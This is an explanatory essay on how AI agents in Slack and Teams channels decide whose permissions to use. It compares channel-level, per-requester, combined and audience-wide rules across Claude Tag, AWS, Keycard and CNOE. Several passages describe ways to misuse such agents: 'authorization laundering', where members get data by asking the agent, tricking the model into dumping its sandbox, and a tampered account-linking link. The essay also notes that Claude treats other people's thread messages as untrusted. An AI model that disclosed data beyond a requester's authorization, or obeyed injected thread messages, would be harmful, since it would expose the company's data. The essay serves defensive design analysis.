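# Chat channels as permission boundaries for AI agents

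## What decides what an AI agent may do in a chat channel

An AI agent in a workplace chat channel is a program that uses a language model to carry out channel members' requests in the company's other systems. It can read source code, query a database or open a ticket, and it posts the result where everyone in the channel can see it. The agent needs permissions in those systems to do any of this. Software companies and security researchers disagree about whose permissions should count: the requester's, the channel's, or those of everyone who will read the answer.

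A product manager may belong to an engineering team's Slack channel without having access to the company's source code repository on GitHub. If the manager asks the agent in that channel how the checkout page calculates a discount, the agent can open the repository, read the relevant file and post an explanation. It can do this because an administrator gave it access to the repository for use in that channel, and the manager is in the channel. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), Anthropic's post about its agent for Slack, presents this outcome as intended. The post calls the arrangement "unusual" and argues that agents working for whole teams need it.

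Several vendors now offer agents of this kind. On June 23, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which lets people in a Slack channel hand work to its Claude model (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout*, 2026). Slack Code followed on August 20 and gives a coding project its own channel with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Cognition, GitHub and Vercel (Constantin, *Slack Code puts Claude and ChatGPT in the same channel*, 2026). Microsoft offers Channel Agents in Teams, which answer questions about a channel's work and were still in public preview according to its April 2026 documentation.

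### Lists, groups, roles and borrowed logins

Access control is the part of a computer system that determines who may do what to which resource. One common form is the access control list, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines as a list of the principals "authorized to have access to some object". A principal is whatever the system grants permissions to, usually a person's account. Each permission covers one form of access, so a person may be able to read a file but not change it.

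Listing every employee on every file soon becomes impractical, so administrators also put groups on the access lists. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, describes lists in which an entry can be one user or a group, such as an email distribution list. Anyone who joins the group gets its access. Role-based access control is similar, but the permissions attach to a role, such as database administrator, and people have them while they hold that role. Unlike a role, which an administrator creates to grant permissions, a group may have been set up to deliver email.

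A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, and it keeps working when the employee who set it up goes home or leaves the company. *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack*, by the security vendor Tenable, groups Claude Tag with deploy bots and workflow automations, which also act under their own identities. According to Anthropic's documentation of December 1, 2026, when Claude works in a channel, it opens pull requests (proposed code changes) through its own GitHub app and reaches every other connected tool through a service account. Anthropic calls this arrangement agent identity.

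An agent can instead borrow a person's access, usually through a standard called OAuth. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains that OAuth grew out of users' need to let one online service reach resources they keep in another. Suppose an engineer connects an agent to GitHub. The agent's software sends the engineer to GitHub's login page, which lists the kinds of access the agent requests. The engineer approves, and GitHub issues a token, a string of characters that stands for the approval. The agent presents the token with each later request and never handles the engineer's password.

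Every step in that sequence assumes a single person. No popular protocol supports an agent shared by a group whose members have different permissions and a common task, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards.

Whichever account the agent uses, security engineers apply the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the permissions its task requires. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program because nobody knows in advance which steps the agent will take. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. The assistant can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. The user gets a report either way, but using the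 hosted service also discloses the records to it.

Zhou and Zhang also separate an agent's permission to read a document from its permission to send it to someone. In a channel, reading a document comes close to sharing it, because every member may see whatever the agent reads to write its answer.

### The confused deputy

An agent with its own accounts raises an old problem in computer security. A program with its own authority can be led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Such a program is called a confused deputy, a name that comes from a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* recounts an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

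Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that wrote debugging output to any file they named. The compiler also kept usage statistics for the programming language in a system directory, and the engineers had given it a license to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing information. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler's license covered that directory, and the billing information was lost.

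Hardy found no faulty line of code. The compiler could not refuse every file name in the system directory, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. Blocking only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license from its makers, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

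Hardy came to prefer capabilities, unforgeable tickets that identify a resource and authorize the holder to use it. With capabilities, the customer hands the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a customer with no ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capabilities are fundamentally different. They also gave the first formal account of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

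An agent in a channel is in much the same position as the compiler, because it has accounts that an administrator set up and takes requests from people whose own permissions may be narrower. Nobody at Tymshare had meant to let customers overwrite the billing file, but an administrator who attaches a repository to an engineering channel may well want every member to benefit, including product managers. In that case, the agent has used its authority as intended. The deputy is confused only if the administrator did not have this person or this use in mind, which a check of the agent's own permissions cannot show.

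### Four rules

To state the alternatives precisely, let c be a channel and u the requester, the person who posts a request to the agent.

- A(c) is the set of things the agent can reach in channel c.
- P(u) is the set of things person u may do directly, without the agent.
- M(c) is the set of people who are members of the channel.

The elements of A(c) and P(u) are actions on resources, such as reading the checkout repository. In Claude Tag, an administrator sets A(c) through bundles, which are named sets of credentials, repositories, allowed sites and instructions. A(c) is the union of what the bundles for the channel, its workspace and the organization's entire Slack allow, as Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* explains.

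The set difference A(c) \ P(u) is the requester's excess access, meaning what an agent will do for a person that the person could not do directly. For the product manager, it includes access to the repository.

The simplest option, the channel rule, permits everything in A(c), no matter who asks. Claude Tag follows this rule in channels. Anthropic says that what Claude can do there "never changes based on who asked", except that people can choose to let it use their own connected accounts on their own tasks.

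The requester rule permits P(u) in any channel. Glean's *Agent identity* describes this as the default for the company's workplace agents, which run with the permissions of whoever invokes them. Claude Tag also switches to the sender's own accounts in one-to-one direct messages, if the sender has connected a Claude account.

A stricter arrangement, here called the double-check rule, permits only A(c) ∩ P(u), which is what appears in both sets. CNOE, an open-source project for engineers who run internal software platforms, has adopted it. CNOE's *RBAC Dynamic Agent and Slack Flow Notes* describes Slack channels as sources of context that do "not grant permission by themselves". In the interface that CNOE (2026) documents, an administrator can preview a request and see separate results for the person's channel membership, the channel's grant and the person's own access. Anthropic plans an additional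 layer of the same kind for organizations with complex clearance structures.

The audience rule is the strictest. It permits only what is in A(c) ∩ P(m) for every m in M(c), so the agent may use only what the channel has and each member could also reach alone. Bhatt and colleagues argue for the underlying principle that all users involved in an interaction must be authorized for any content the model draws on. M(c) slightly understates the real audience, since people who join later may be able to read the history.

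*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) applies the principle to Slack. Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, which sells identity software, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In the paper's example, an agent in a shared channel uses a chief financial officer's login. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, and the agent retrieves files that the officer may open and posts executive salaries where everyone in the channel can see them. Checking the analyst's own permissions would have stopped that request, but it would not have kept the salaries out of the channel if the officer had asked the same question there.

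### One channel, three people

Suppose a channel has three members: an engineer, the product manager and an outside designer. An administrator has given the agent read access to the code repository, the sales database and the ticket tracker, so A(c) = {code, sales, tickets}. The members' own permissions are as follows:

- P(engineer) = {code, sales, tickets, incident notes}
- P(manager) = {sales, tickets, roadmap}
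- P(designer) = {tickets, design files}

The table shows what the agent may read under each rule, depending on who asks.

| Rule | Engineer asks | Product manager asks | Designer asks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Channel: A(c) | code, sales, tickets | code, sales, tickets | code, sales, tickets |
| Requester: P(u) | code, sales, tickets, incident notes | sales, tickets, roadmap | tickets, design files |
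| Double-check: A(c) ∩ P(u) | code, sales, tickets | sales, tickets | tickets |
| Audience: A(c) ∩ P(m) for every m in M(c) | tickets | tickets | tickets |

The agent can answer the product manager's question about the checkout code only under the channel rule. Under that rule, the engineer has no excess access, the manager has excess access to code, and the designer has excess access to both code and sales.

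The requester rule removes all of that excess but can expose restricted information to others in the channel. If the manager asks about the confidential roadmap, the agent may read it and post the answer in front of two people who cannot open it. The double-check rule prevents this because the roadmap is not in A(c), but when the engineer asks about the code, the designer still reads the reply. The audience rule prevents that too, but it also stops the engineer from using the agent on the team's own code in the team's own channel.

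Because the requester is a member of the channel, the audience rule never permits more than the double-check rule, and the double-check rule never permits more than the channel rule. The requester rule falls outside this ordering because it can let the agent reach things that nobody gave the channel. An administrator can make the channel, double-check and audience rules agree by putting in A(c) only what every member has. Anthropic notes that administrators can do this by fitting a channel's profile to its least-privileged member. In this example that member is the designer, so the agent could use only the tickets.

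### Why the boundary is de facto

Now someone invites a finance analyst, who can open the sales database but neither the code nor the tickets. Under the channel rule, the analyst can immediately have the agent read all three. Under the double-check rule, the analyst can get only sales figures, and nothing changes for the other members. Under the audience rule, the agent could previously read only the tickets. Because the analyst can't open those, the agent can now read nothing for anyone in the channel.

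Under the channel rule, inviting someone to a conversation also grants them access, and the person who sends the invitation may never have seen the agent's settings. The channel acts as an access control list, though its creator may have wanted only a place to talk. Microsoft describes Teams channels as a space where teams manage their work and communicate with stakeholders, but a stakeholder may need the news without needing the tools. A support lead might join to hear about outages early, or a salesperson to learn when a feature will ship. Email distribution lists already served for both communication and access control wherever administrators put them on access control lists, but a person on such a list still had to find and open the file, while a member of a channel with an agent only has to ask.

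The agent may not add its own check on who can use it. By default, anyone in the connected Slack workspace can call on Claude in a channel, according to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*, although the organization can restrict this to people with Claude accounts or, on the Enterprise plan, to particular roles. In most Slack workspaces, anyone can also join a public channel. Anthropic therefore warns administrators that, for a bundle on a public channel, "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control", and advises them to keep elevated credentials in private channels. An existing member has to let each newcomer into a private channel, but may consider only whether that person belongs in the conversation.

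## The case for giving the channel its own access

Anthropic recommends the channel rule despite its warning about public channels. Noah Zweben, who works on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, explains why in the company's June 2026 post on agent identity. Zweben argues that letting an agent use a person's login works for one person with one assistant but fails when a team shares the agent.

### Where a borrowed login fails

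Anthropic's post describes a channel where three engineers and a product manager debug together. All four steer the agent, and in Zweben's view, no one person's permissions would always be the right ones for it to use. In Claude Tag, each Slack thread has one continuing session, and anyone in the channel can continue it by replying, according to Anthropic's glossary of December 3, 2026.

Suppose an engineer asks why a payment failed, and the agent reads the payments code. The product manager, who can't open that code, then asks in the same thread whether gift cards have the same fault. Under the requester rule, the agent's permissions shrink when the manager speaks, but the code is already in its session. The agent would have to discard what it has read, refuse a natural follow-up question, or answer from code the manager isn't allowed to see. If the channel has its own access, the agent's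 permissions stay the same when a different person speaks.

Some tasks have no requester. Zweben writes that the length of task an agent can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, and that agents now schedule their own work and react to events long after the person who asked has logged off. In Claude Tag, anyone in a channel can set up a routine, such as a daily digest, and it runs with the channel's access instead of its creator's. When an event triggers a task, there is no user u whose permissions P(u) the agent could check. A company could treat the routine's creator as the requester, but the digest would then break when that person changed teams and lost access to one of its sources.

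An agent that uses a person's login can also open that person's files. In Kolhe's example, an agent with a chief financial officer's login posted salaries in a shared channel. An agent that has only its own accounts can't open the officer's files unless an administrator has given it access to them. Zweben concludes that a shared channel "can never become a side door into someone's private documents".

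That holds only if administrators connect the right accounts. Tenable reported in July that for services such as Google Drive, a bundle reused the login of the administrator who had connected the service. An administrator who connected a personal Drive account would therefore have opened it to the whole channel. In its documentation of December 5, Anthropic tells administrators to create a dedicated account for Claude in each service, because "whatever the connected account can read or write" is available to every member.

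A single identity is also easier to shut off. Revoking it ends Claude's access everywhere it was used, which Zweben says takes much less effort than auditing an agent's actions across dozens of employees' accounts. The cutoff can be delayed on systems that accept a short-lived signed token from Claude in place of a stored key. According to Anthropic's *Identity token reference*, Claude stops using such a connection within about a minute after an administrator removes it, but a token it already has for a company's own gateway can stay valid for up to ten minutes. Revoking a shared identity also cuts off everyone who relied on it, so it is better suited to stopping a misbehaving agent than to removing one person's access.

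Tenable adds that channel permissions limit powerful users, who cannot bring their own privileges into the channel. For example, a database administrator may be able to delete a production table directly. In a channel where Claude's database key is read-only, the administrator can't have Claude delete the table, and Claude can't delete it by misreading an instruction. In the notation of the four rules, Claude cannot use the permissions in P(u) \ A(c). The double-check rule also provides this protection, but the requester rule does not.

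Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) reports that an internal version of the product creates 65% of the product team's code. The figure shows that a team can get a great deal of work out of a shared agent, but Anthropic doesn't compare this agent with one that used each person's own permissions, so we can't tell whether it needed the channel rule to do that work.

### From message to answer

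Anthropic's December 1 documentation describes how a request moves through Claude Tag. Suppose the product manager wants to know how many orders failed last week, and the answer is in the company's data warehouse, a database for reporting.

1. The manager tags Claude in the channel and asks the question. Claude opens a session in the thread under that message.
2. Anthropic's servers start a sandbox for the thread, which is an isolated environment where Claude can write files and run code. The sandbox holds none of the credentials that the company has given Claude.
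3. Claude sends a query to the warehouse. The query has to cross Agent Proxy, the network boundary between the sandbox and everything outside it, which compares the destination with the rules for that channel.
4. If a rule matches, Agent Proxy fetches the credential from a separate store and attaches it to the query. The model and the sandbox never receive the key.
5. The warehouse returns the figures, and Claude posts the answer in the thread under its own name.

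Agent Proxy sends each credential only to the sites that an administrator listed for it. An administrator can also allow a site without supplying a credential, such as a public status page. Agent Proxy blocks requests to any other site, and Claude names the blocked site in the thread so that an administrator can add it. New setups allow certain software package registries and developer sites by default. Requests to GitHub instead go through a proxy that limits Claude to the private repositories an administrator has granted to the channel.

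This design protects the keys. Someone who tricked the model into printing everything in its sandbox would not get the warehouse key, because the sandbox never contained it. But anyone in the channel can get the data without the key by asking Claude to run the query. Similarly, Tymshare's customer lacked the compiler's permission to write in the system directory but still destroyed the billing information.

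The signed token that Claude presents to some cloud systems identifies the organization, the agent, the Slack workspace and the channel, so a company that runs its own gateway in front of a database can reject every request from the marketing channel. But the token carries "no claims about the person behind the request", so the company can't use it to tell an engineer from a product manager in the same channel.

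Claude Tag also has no setting for which folders, pages or projects Claude may open inside a connected service, so Anthropic's documentation of December 4 tells administrators to limit what the account itself can access. For Google Drive, that means sharing only the relevant folders with Claude's Google account. An administrator can restrict a credential to reading, or to certain parts of a service's API, but these restrictions don't control which records the service returns.

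### How bundles combine

An administrator can attach a bundle to all of Slack, to one workspace or to one channel, and each channel inherits whatever applies above it. Consider a retailer with two Slack workspaces, Product and Sales, and three bundles:

- The bundle for all of Slack has an account in the ticket tracker and a company-wide warehouse key, which can read every reporting table.
- The bundle for the Product workspace adds the storefront repository and an account in the monitoring system.
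- The bundle for #checkout, a private channel in Product, adds the payments repository and a second warehouse key. This key can read and change the checkout tables but can't open anything else.

| Channel | Repositories | Other accounts | Warehouse key in use |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| #sales-east, in Sales | none | tickets | company-wide |
| #product-news, in Product | storefront | tickets, monitoring | company-wide |
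| #checkout, in Product | storefront, payments | tickets, monitoring | checkout only |

The #checkout channel gets both repositories, because Anthropic's system combines repositories from every bundle that applies. But it can use only one of the two warehouse keys. When two bundles hold credentials for the same host (server address), Claude uses the one from the narrowest scope. A channel's credential takes precedence over its workspace's, which takes precedence over the one for all of Slack.

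Now someone in #checkout asks how many people clicked on last month's advertisements. That number is in a reporting table that the company-wide key can read but the checkout key can't, so the warehouse rejects Claude's query with a 403 (permission denied) error. Claude does not try again with the company-wide key. Claude can answer the same question in #sales-east, so attaching a bundle to #checkout has removed access that Claude used to have in #checkout.

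The set A(c) is therefore a union with an exception. Let R(s) be the repositories granted at scope s, let k(h, c) be the narrowest-scope credential for host h in channel c, and let D(k) be what credential k permits. For repositories and credentials,

A(c) = R(Slack) ∪ R(workspace) ∪ R(channel) ∪ ⋃ₕ D(k(h, c)).

The lack of a fallback will puzzle people in #checkout, but it lets an administrator reduce a channel's access by giving it a weaker key. If Claude tried each key in turn, it would use the stronger company-wide key whenever the weaker one failed. Anthropic advises against attaching two credentials for one host at the same scope, where administrators can't set the order: "if you can't predict which key acts, neither can a security review".

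Repositories have no such override, so to keep the storefront code out of #product-news, an administrator has to remove the grant from the Product workspace and add it to each channel that needs it. The level at which an administrator first grants access therefore matters, and one of Claude Tag's defaults is the broadest level. The first credential an administrator adds for a service from the main connectors page works in every workspace and channel as soon as it's saved. Adding the credential from a channel's own page, or from a bundle that applies only to that channel, avoids this.

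Bundles and scopes can also include written instructions, and Claude reads all that apply. Anthropic describes custom instructions as guidance, "not an enforced guardrail". If a company-wide instruction is never to discuss salaries, Claude will usually comply, but any salary table that its key can open remains in A(c).

Information can also reach channels that lack the access used to obtain it. Claude can save notes from a public channel, and its sessions in every other channel of the workspace will read them. A person in one public channel can also ask Claude to post in another, and Claude then works with the first channel's access. However, Claude keeps notes from a private channel within that channel and doesn't post from there to any other.

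### An earlier version at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already offered the channel rule for a simpler kind of chatbot, though Zweben calls the rule unusual. AWS Chatbot, now called Amazon Q Developer in chat applications, lets people run commands on their company's Amazon cloud accounts from Slack or Teams. AWS dates the policy that lets the service act in those accounts to November 18, 2019, more than six years before Claude Tag.

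AWS's *Understanding Amazon Q Developer in chat applications permissions* describes two ways to decide what a channel member may do. A channel role gives every member the same permissions. With user roles, each member has to choose a role before doing anything, so two people in one channel can have different permissions. Guardrail policies cap what anyone in the channel can do under either kind of role, so tight guardrails restrict even an employee whose user role allows everything.

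If G(c) is what the guardrails allow, a member acting through the channel role can do role(c) ∩ G(c), and a member with a user role can do role(u) ∩ G(c). The channel role therefore works like the channel rule, except that the guardrails limit what it allows. User roles resemble the double-check rule, with the guardrails in place of the channel's access.

Guardrails were in place by late 2021, though AWS's page doesn't date the introduction of either kind of role. On November 28, 2021, AWS added commands that create, change and delete cloud resources. By default, it gave existing channels a guardrail that limited them to the earlier commands, most of which only read information. Administrators could remove this guardrail, but AWS strongly recommended that they check their roles and other guardrails first.

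AWS has been less cautious in its code library for setting up these channels. The default guardrail there is a policy called AdministratorAccess, according to AWS. It permits everything an administrator can do, so it blocks almost nothing, and what members can do depends on the roles alone.

AWS recommends a channel role when the members "are similar users" or typically perform the same actions. It recommends user roles for a diverse channel, or one where newcomers shouldn't be able to act as soon as they join. In effect, AWS recommends the channel rule where it gives members little extra access, since similar users could do most of the same things without the chatbot. Zweben's three engineers and a product manager are not similar users in this sense.

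The Amazon service also has controls that apply regardless of what a channel's role allows. It blocks some commands whose output everyone in the channel could otherwise read, including those that retrieve stored passwords or download files from Amazon's S3 storage service. A company can also rule out shared channel permissions by adopting an organization-wide policy that supports only user roles, as a sample from AWS shows.

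### Access by asking

The main criticism of Claude Tag is that permission belongs to the agent, so people can gain access by asking it. The most detailed versions of this criticism come from people who work for companies that sell security products. An unsigned July post from Tenable, which sells software that finds weaknesses in companies' systems, notes that nothing connects the Slack user who typed the request to that user's permissions in the connected service.

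Tenable contrasts this with Slack's own GitHub integration, which uses each person's GitHub login and shows them only what they can already see on GitHub. A company can have both in one channel. The GitHub integration would then not show the product manager the checkout code, but Claude would still explain that code to them.

Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, calls this "authorization laundering" and equates it with the confused deputy problem. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, published the article on August 11. Borah works on product strategy at Akto, which sells security software for AI agents and has the same text on its blog. In Borah's example, a product manager has Claude roll back a deployment, returning a live system to an earlier version, which the manager could not have done directly. Excess access can therefore let people change a system as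 well as read from it.

Borah also says the design solves a real problem, because it keeps personal accounts out of shared channels and gives every action an owner whose access administrators can revoke. The objection is that an agent's identity establishes who acted, but not who authorized the action or who should see the result.

The label "laundering," like "confused deputy," fits only access that no administrator meant to give. Someone had to give Claude permission to roll back deployments in that channel, perhaps so that whoever was awake during an outage could use it. The label fits better if an administrator connects the warehouse for one team without noticing that the warehouse's first credential now works in every channel.

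Tenable reported its concerns to Anthropic on June 30, 2026, a week after the launch, through HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security problems to companies. Anthropic replied just over two hours later with what Tenable calls "a detailed clarification" of the access model. The next day, Tenable sent observations about how administrators configure the product. On July 2, Anthropic said it had passed the observations to the product team to consider for the setup process and documentation. Tenable mentions no change to the access rule, so Anthropic seems to have defended the rule as intended and treated the setup as what might need work.

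The post Tenable then published is milder than Borah's article. It says that channel invitations "do not confer new permissions on the invitee", while Anthropic's documentation says that a bundle on a public channel "grants its access to anyone who joins". Tenable is right that P(u) stays the same, because GitHub's list of people who can open the repository doesn't change when the product manager joins the channel. But the manager can still learn what is in the code. Anthropic's wording better describes the risk that the wrong people will see something. Tenable's wording is useful to anyone checking permissions, because it implies that GitHub's list will not show everyone who can get at the code.

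Anthropic's planned user-level check, which would apply the double-check rule, would partly address the criticism. The company has also announced just-in-time grants, which would let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently expanding what the agent can do. Tenable says organizations will be able to combine the user-level check with the channel's access, or rely on user identity alone in a given channel.

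In August, Borah advised companies to set up Claude Tag as if the user-level check did not exist and to add their own safeguards in the meantime. The advice still applies because, according to Anthropic's December 1 documentation, everyone in a channel has the same capability. But companies can't easily build the missing check themselves, because the token that reaches their systems doesn't identify the requester. They can restrict who may call on Claude, and Tenable reports that Claude then treats other people's messages in a thread as untrusted. That setting can allow or block the product manager's use of Claude, but it can't let the manager ask about tickets while keeping the code off limits.

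Curity, which sells identity software, questions how far this approach extends beyond Anthropic's product. Its *AI Agent Access Control* argues that the approach works there because Anthropic built and operates the only agent, so administrators have already decided to trust it. A Slack Code channel can contain agents from five companies, and an administrator who gives the channel its own access would be trusting all of them with it.

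### How much access to start with

Zweben writes that the teams that get the most out of Claude "grant it generous access from the start" and reduce it later. Generous access helps because each connected system makes the others more useful. Claude can combine information from Slack, Google Drive, the ticket tracker and the data warehouse to answer questions that it couldn't answer from any one of them.

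The same section of the post also advises more caution, telling administrators to start with a baseline profile in a few channels, read the record of what Claude did, and extend access "one deliberate grant at a time". Administrators can follow both pieces of advice if "generous" refers to the number of tools and "few" to the number of channels. A diagram in the post supports this reading, with broad, low-risk tools in shared channels and personal or team-specific ones in direct messages. But an administrator who remembers only the line about generous access could reasonably connect every tool to every channel on the first day. Pluto Security, another security vendor, counted 46 tools in Claude Tag's catalog, including the payment service Stripe and the customer database Salesforce.

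Borah objects that each channel then holds credentials that stay live until someone revokes them. The more systems those credentials give access to, the more damage a single mistake or misread instruction can do. Borah would start with the fewest permissions that work, make them read-only, and expand them only when there is evidence of need.

Read-only access limits the damage Claude can do, but it does little to limit disclosure, since Claude only needs to read the checkout code to answer the product manager's question about it. A company worried about this has to look at what each account can open, and the risk is harder to judge when Claude combines sources. For example, a ticket and a sales table may each be harmless to share in a channel, while an answer drawn from both would reveal which customer is about to leave.

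Anthropic's later documentation is closer to Borah's position than to the line about generous access. It recommends read-only credentials wherever reading is enough, and a separate bundle for each capability. In its example, a platform engineering channel gets three bundles, for reading data, changing code and monitoring systems, while a sales and marketing analytics channel gets only the data-reading bundle.

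Zweben bases the advice to start with generous access on Anthropic's own experience of running Claude Tag, and reports no measurements. Teams that were keen on the agent may have both connected more tools and found more uses for it, in which case the early access didn't cause their success. The advice also depends on teams reducing access later, and Zweben doesn't say how often they do.

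## The case for checking people's own permissions

A channel's initial access would matter less if the agent also checked the permissions of the person asking. Members of a channel with broad access would then get only what they could already reach, and the product manager would not get an explanation of the checkout code. The argument is that the company has already decided who may open its repository, and a chat invitation shouldn't overrule that decision. On a stricter view, the agent should check the permissions of everyone who will read the answer.

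### A token for each person

Girouard, in *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent* (2026), describes a company with nearly a thousand home-grown agents. Each agent uses one fixed token for everyone, so the systems behind the agents can't identify the person making a request. Girouard works at Keycard, which sells software to fix this.

Slack can't supply the missing identity by itself. It tells the agent's software who sent a message, but it doesn't provide anything that GitHub or a data warehouse would accept as that person's login. Keycard's example agent obtains one in four steps:

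1. The product manager connects a Keycard account once, and the agent's software links it to the manager's Slack ID.
2. When the manager asks a question, the software presents the manager's identity and the agent's own to Keycard and requests access to one service, such as GitHub.
3. Keycard considers the person, the agent and the service together. If it approves, it issues a token that expires within minutes and permits only what the manager may do.
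4. The agent reads from GitHub with that token and posts the answer through its own Slack account.

Before the model starts work, the software requests a token for every connected service, then gives the model tools only for the services it received tokens for. Two people in the same channel can therefore get different tools from the same agent. Keycard's audit record identifies both the person and the agent. South recommends that the token itself identify both, and calls this delegation, as opposed to impersonation, where a service can't tell the agent from the person.

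Setup takes work because each person has to authorize each service before the agent can act for them there. Twenty people using five services could require 100 authorizations, compared with five for a shared identity. For people who have no account in a service, Keycard falls back on a service account, and someone has to maintain Keycard's own list of who may use it.

The connection between Slack IDs and other accounts also becomes a target. An early version of Keycard's agent sent people a web link for connecting their accounts, and the link contained a Slack ID that anyone could change. An attacker could insert their own ID and send the link to a colleague. When the colleague logged in, the attacker's Slack account would gain the colleague's access. Keycard now signs the whole request so that nobody can alter it.

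Girouard, whose company sells per-user access, thinks the effort is worthwhile for an agent that works for one person at a time. But for an agent that serves a whole channel, Girouard writes that "its own identity is usually the right principal", which is also Anthropic's view.

### Checking the channel and the person

Per-user tokens implement the requester rule, so they can bring files into a channel where nobody meant to share them. The double-check rule, A(c) ∩ P(u), adds the channel's limit. In CNOE's specification, the software uses the Slack channel to identify which team a request concerns. The person making the request must separately have permission for that team, the agent and the tool.

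CNOE's example is DevOps Helper, an agent the platform team shares. It can read pull requests and issues on GitHub and tickets in Jira. Suppose a salesperson joins the platform team's channel and asks the agent to summarize a pull request. If the salesperson's Slack account isn't connected to a company identity, the bot doesn't process the request and replies with a short-lived link for connecting the two.

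Once the accounts are linked, the software checks whether the salesperson may use DevOps Helper, and it repeats the check just before the agent runs. When the agent calls GitHub, a gateway looks up in a permissions database whether this person may use this agent and whether this agent may use this tool. The database has no entry for the salesperson, so the gateway blocks the call. This is a runtime check, meaning the software around the model performs it, so nothing the model writes can override it.

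CNOE describes checks on people, agents and tools, but none on individual documents. Suppose an engineer may use the tool that opens pull requests, and the tool logs in to GitHub with a shared account. The engineer can then have the agent open a pull request in any repository the shared account can reach, including those the engineer can't access directly. The engineer wouldn't gain this extra access if the tool used the engineer's own token. A company that adopts the double-check rule therefore also has to decide how finely the software should compare permissions, for example by tool or by repository.

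### Personal connectors in Claude Tag

Claude Tag now lets people use their own accounts in a channel, but it does not apply the double-check rule. Anthropic announced this feature, called personal connectors in channels, on September 24, 2026, according to *Claude Tag*, a page of notes on the personal site of a writer named Sébastien. In Anthropic's example, Priya is in a channel with access to GitHub and asks Claude to compare a plan in her Google Drive with what the team has shipped. Claude reads the merged pull requests through the channel's connection and the plan through Priya's own account. Before September, it could not have read the plan.

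Anthropic's documentation of early December 2026 describes the safeguards. The first time a task needs a person's own accounts, Claude posts a prompt in the thread that only that person can see. The prompt offers three choices:

- "Allow" lets Claude use the accounts and post results directly, unless an automatic check flags something that looks sensitive.
- "Allow with review" makes Claude hold every result until the person approves it.
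- "Don't allow" declines the request.

The person can save either of the first two choices for future requests. Claude does the detailed work in a session that only that person can open, so others in the channel see only what Claude posts. If a colleague makes a new request in the thread, Claude handles it with the channel's access. Claude is designed to treat the colleague's other messages as information about the task, so a reply such as "post the whole document" should not change what it does.

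Everyone in the channel still shares the connections that an administrator attached to it. If one of those connections can open a document that the requester can't, Claude will still read and summarize it for the requester, according to Anthropic's documentation. Let C(u) be what Claude can reach through person u's own accounts, which is a subset of P(u). In the channel, that person can now get A(c) ∪ C(u), whereas the double-check rule would permit only A(c) ∩ P(u). Personal connectors therefore give the product manager more access without removing any of the excess, so Claude will still explain the checkout code.

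A company can come close to the requester rule by attaching almost nothing to the channel, so that people have to rely on their own accounts. Anthropic suggests this to administrators as one option, according to *Claude Tag*. The channel's routines would then have access to very little, because they never use personal accounts. A company that wants the opposite has no setting to turn off personal connectors in channels, although an Enterprise administrator can require people to review every result.

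In June, Anthropic argued that a shared channel could never give people a way into private documents because it contained no personal logins. People can now bring those logins in, so they have to rely on the prompt, their own review and the automatic check. The check, which Anthropic calls "a screen, not a guarantee", looks for topics such as passwords, pay, health and unannounced plans. It doesn't test whether the other people in the channel have the requester's access. An engineer might use a personal GitHub account to ask about restricted but unremarkable code. None of the listed topics clearly covers such code, so Claude might post the explanation where the outside designer can read it.

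### The check that Anthropic announced in June

The user-level check that Anthropic announced in June, called the "identity-aware overlay", would add the double-check rule that personal connectors lack. It doesn't seem to have shipped. In early December, Anthropic still said that everyone in a channel gets the same capability, which would be wrong wherever the overlay was in use. In August, Borah's article for the Cloud Security Alliance listed the control as "announced but not yet shipped". The overlay doesn't appear in Anthropic's *Release notes* through November 12, but neither does the September launch of personal connectors in channels, so its absence is weak evidence. The November 5 entry does announce unspecified "additional access controls" for Enterprise plans.

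Just-in-time grants, the one-time approvals for sensitive actions that Anthropic announced at the same time, are harder to be sure about. Neither the release notes nor the December documentation of agent identity mentions them. The prompt for personal connectors looks similar, but it only lets people bring in access they already have.

Just-in-time grants would need a check on the person who approves the action. Keycard learned this when building an agent with eve, a framework from the software company Vercel. In the version Keycard used, anyone in the channel could approve a request, so Keycard added its own check. Girouard recounts that at a company meeting, a colleague clicked to approve deleting a ticket, and the software refused because the colleague wasn't allowed to delete it.

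### Scheduled work and shared threads

Checking the requester's permissions is simplest when one person asks a question and waits for the answer. South gives a harder example, an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee by ordering hardware, creating an account in the human resources system and enrolling the person in benefits. A token tied to someone's login session would expire long before the agent finished.

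South would give this agent its own lasting identity and have it consult a person about exceptions, such as a signing bonus above the usual limit. The agent can use a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication to send an approval request to that person's device, and continue with other steps while it waits. But an attacker who steals a lasting identity can act in several company systems for a long time.

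Girouard also recommends two identities, the requester's for requested work and the agent's own for scheduled jobs. Personal connectors divide the work in the same way. This arrangement can let people use scheduled jobs to get information they aren't allowed to request. Suppose the product manager isn't allowed to ask about the payments code but can schedule a daily summary of changes to it. The job runs under the agent's identity, and the manager reads the summary the next morning. A company that checks requesters therefore also needs to check who sets up scheduled work and what that work will read.

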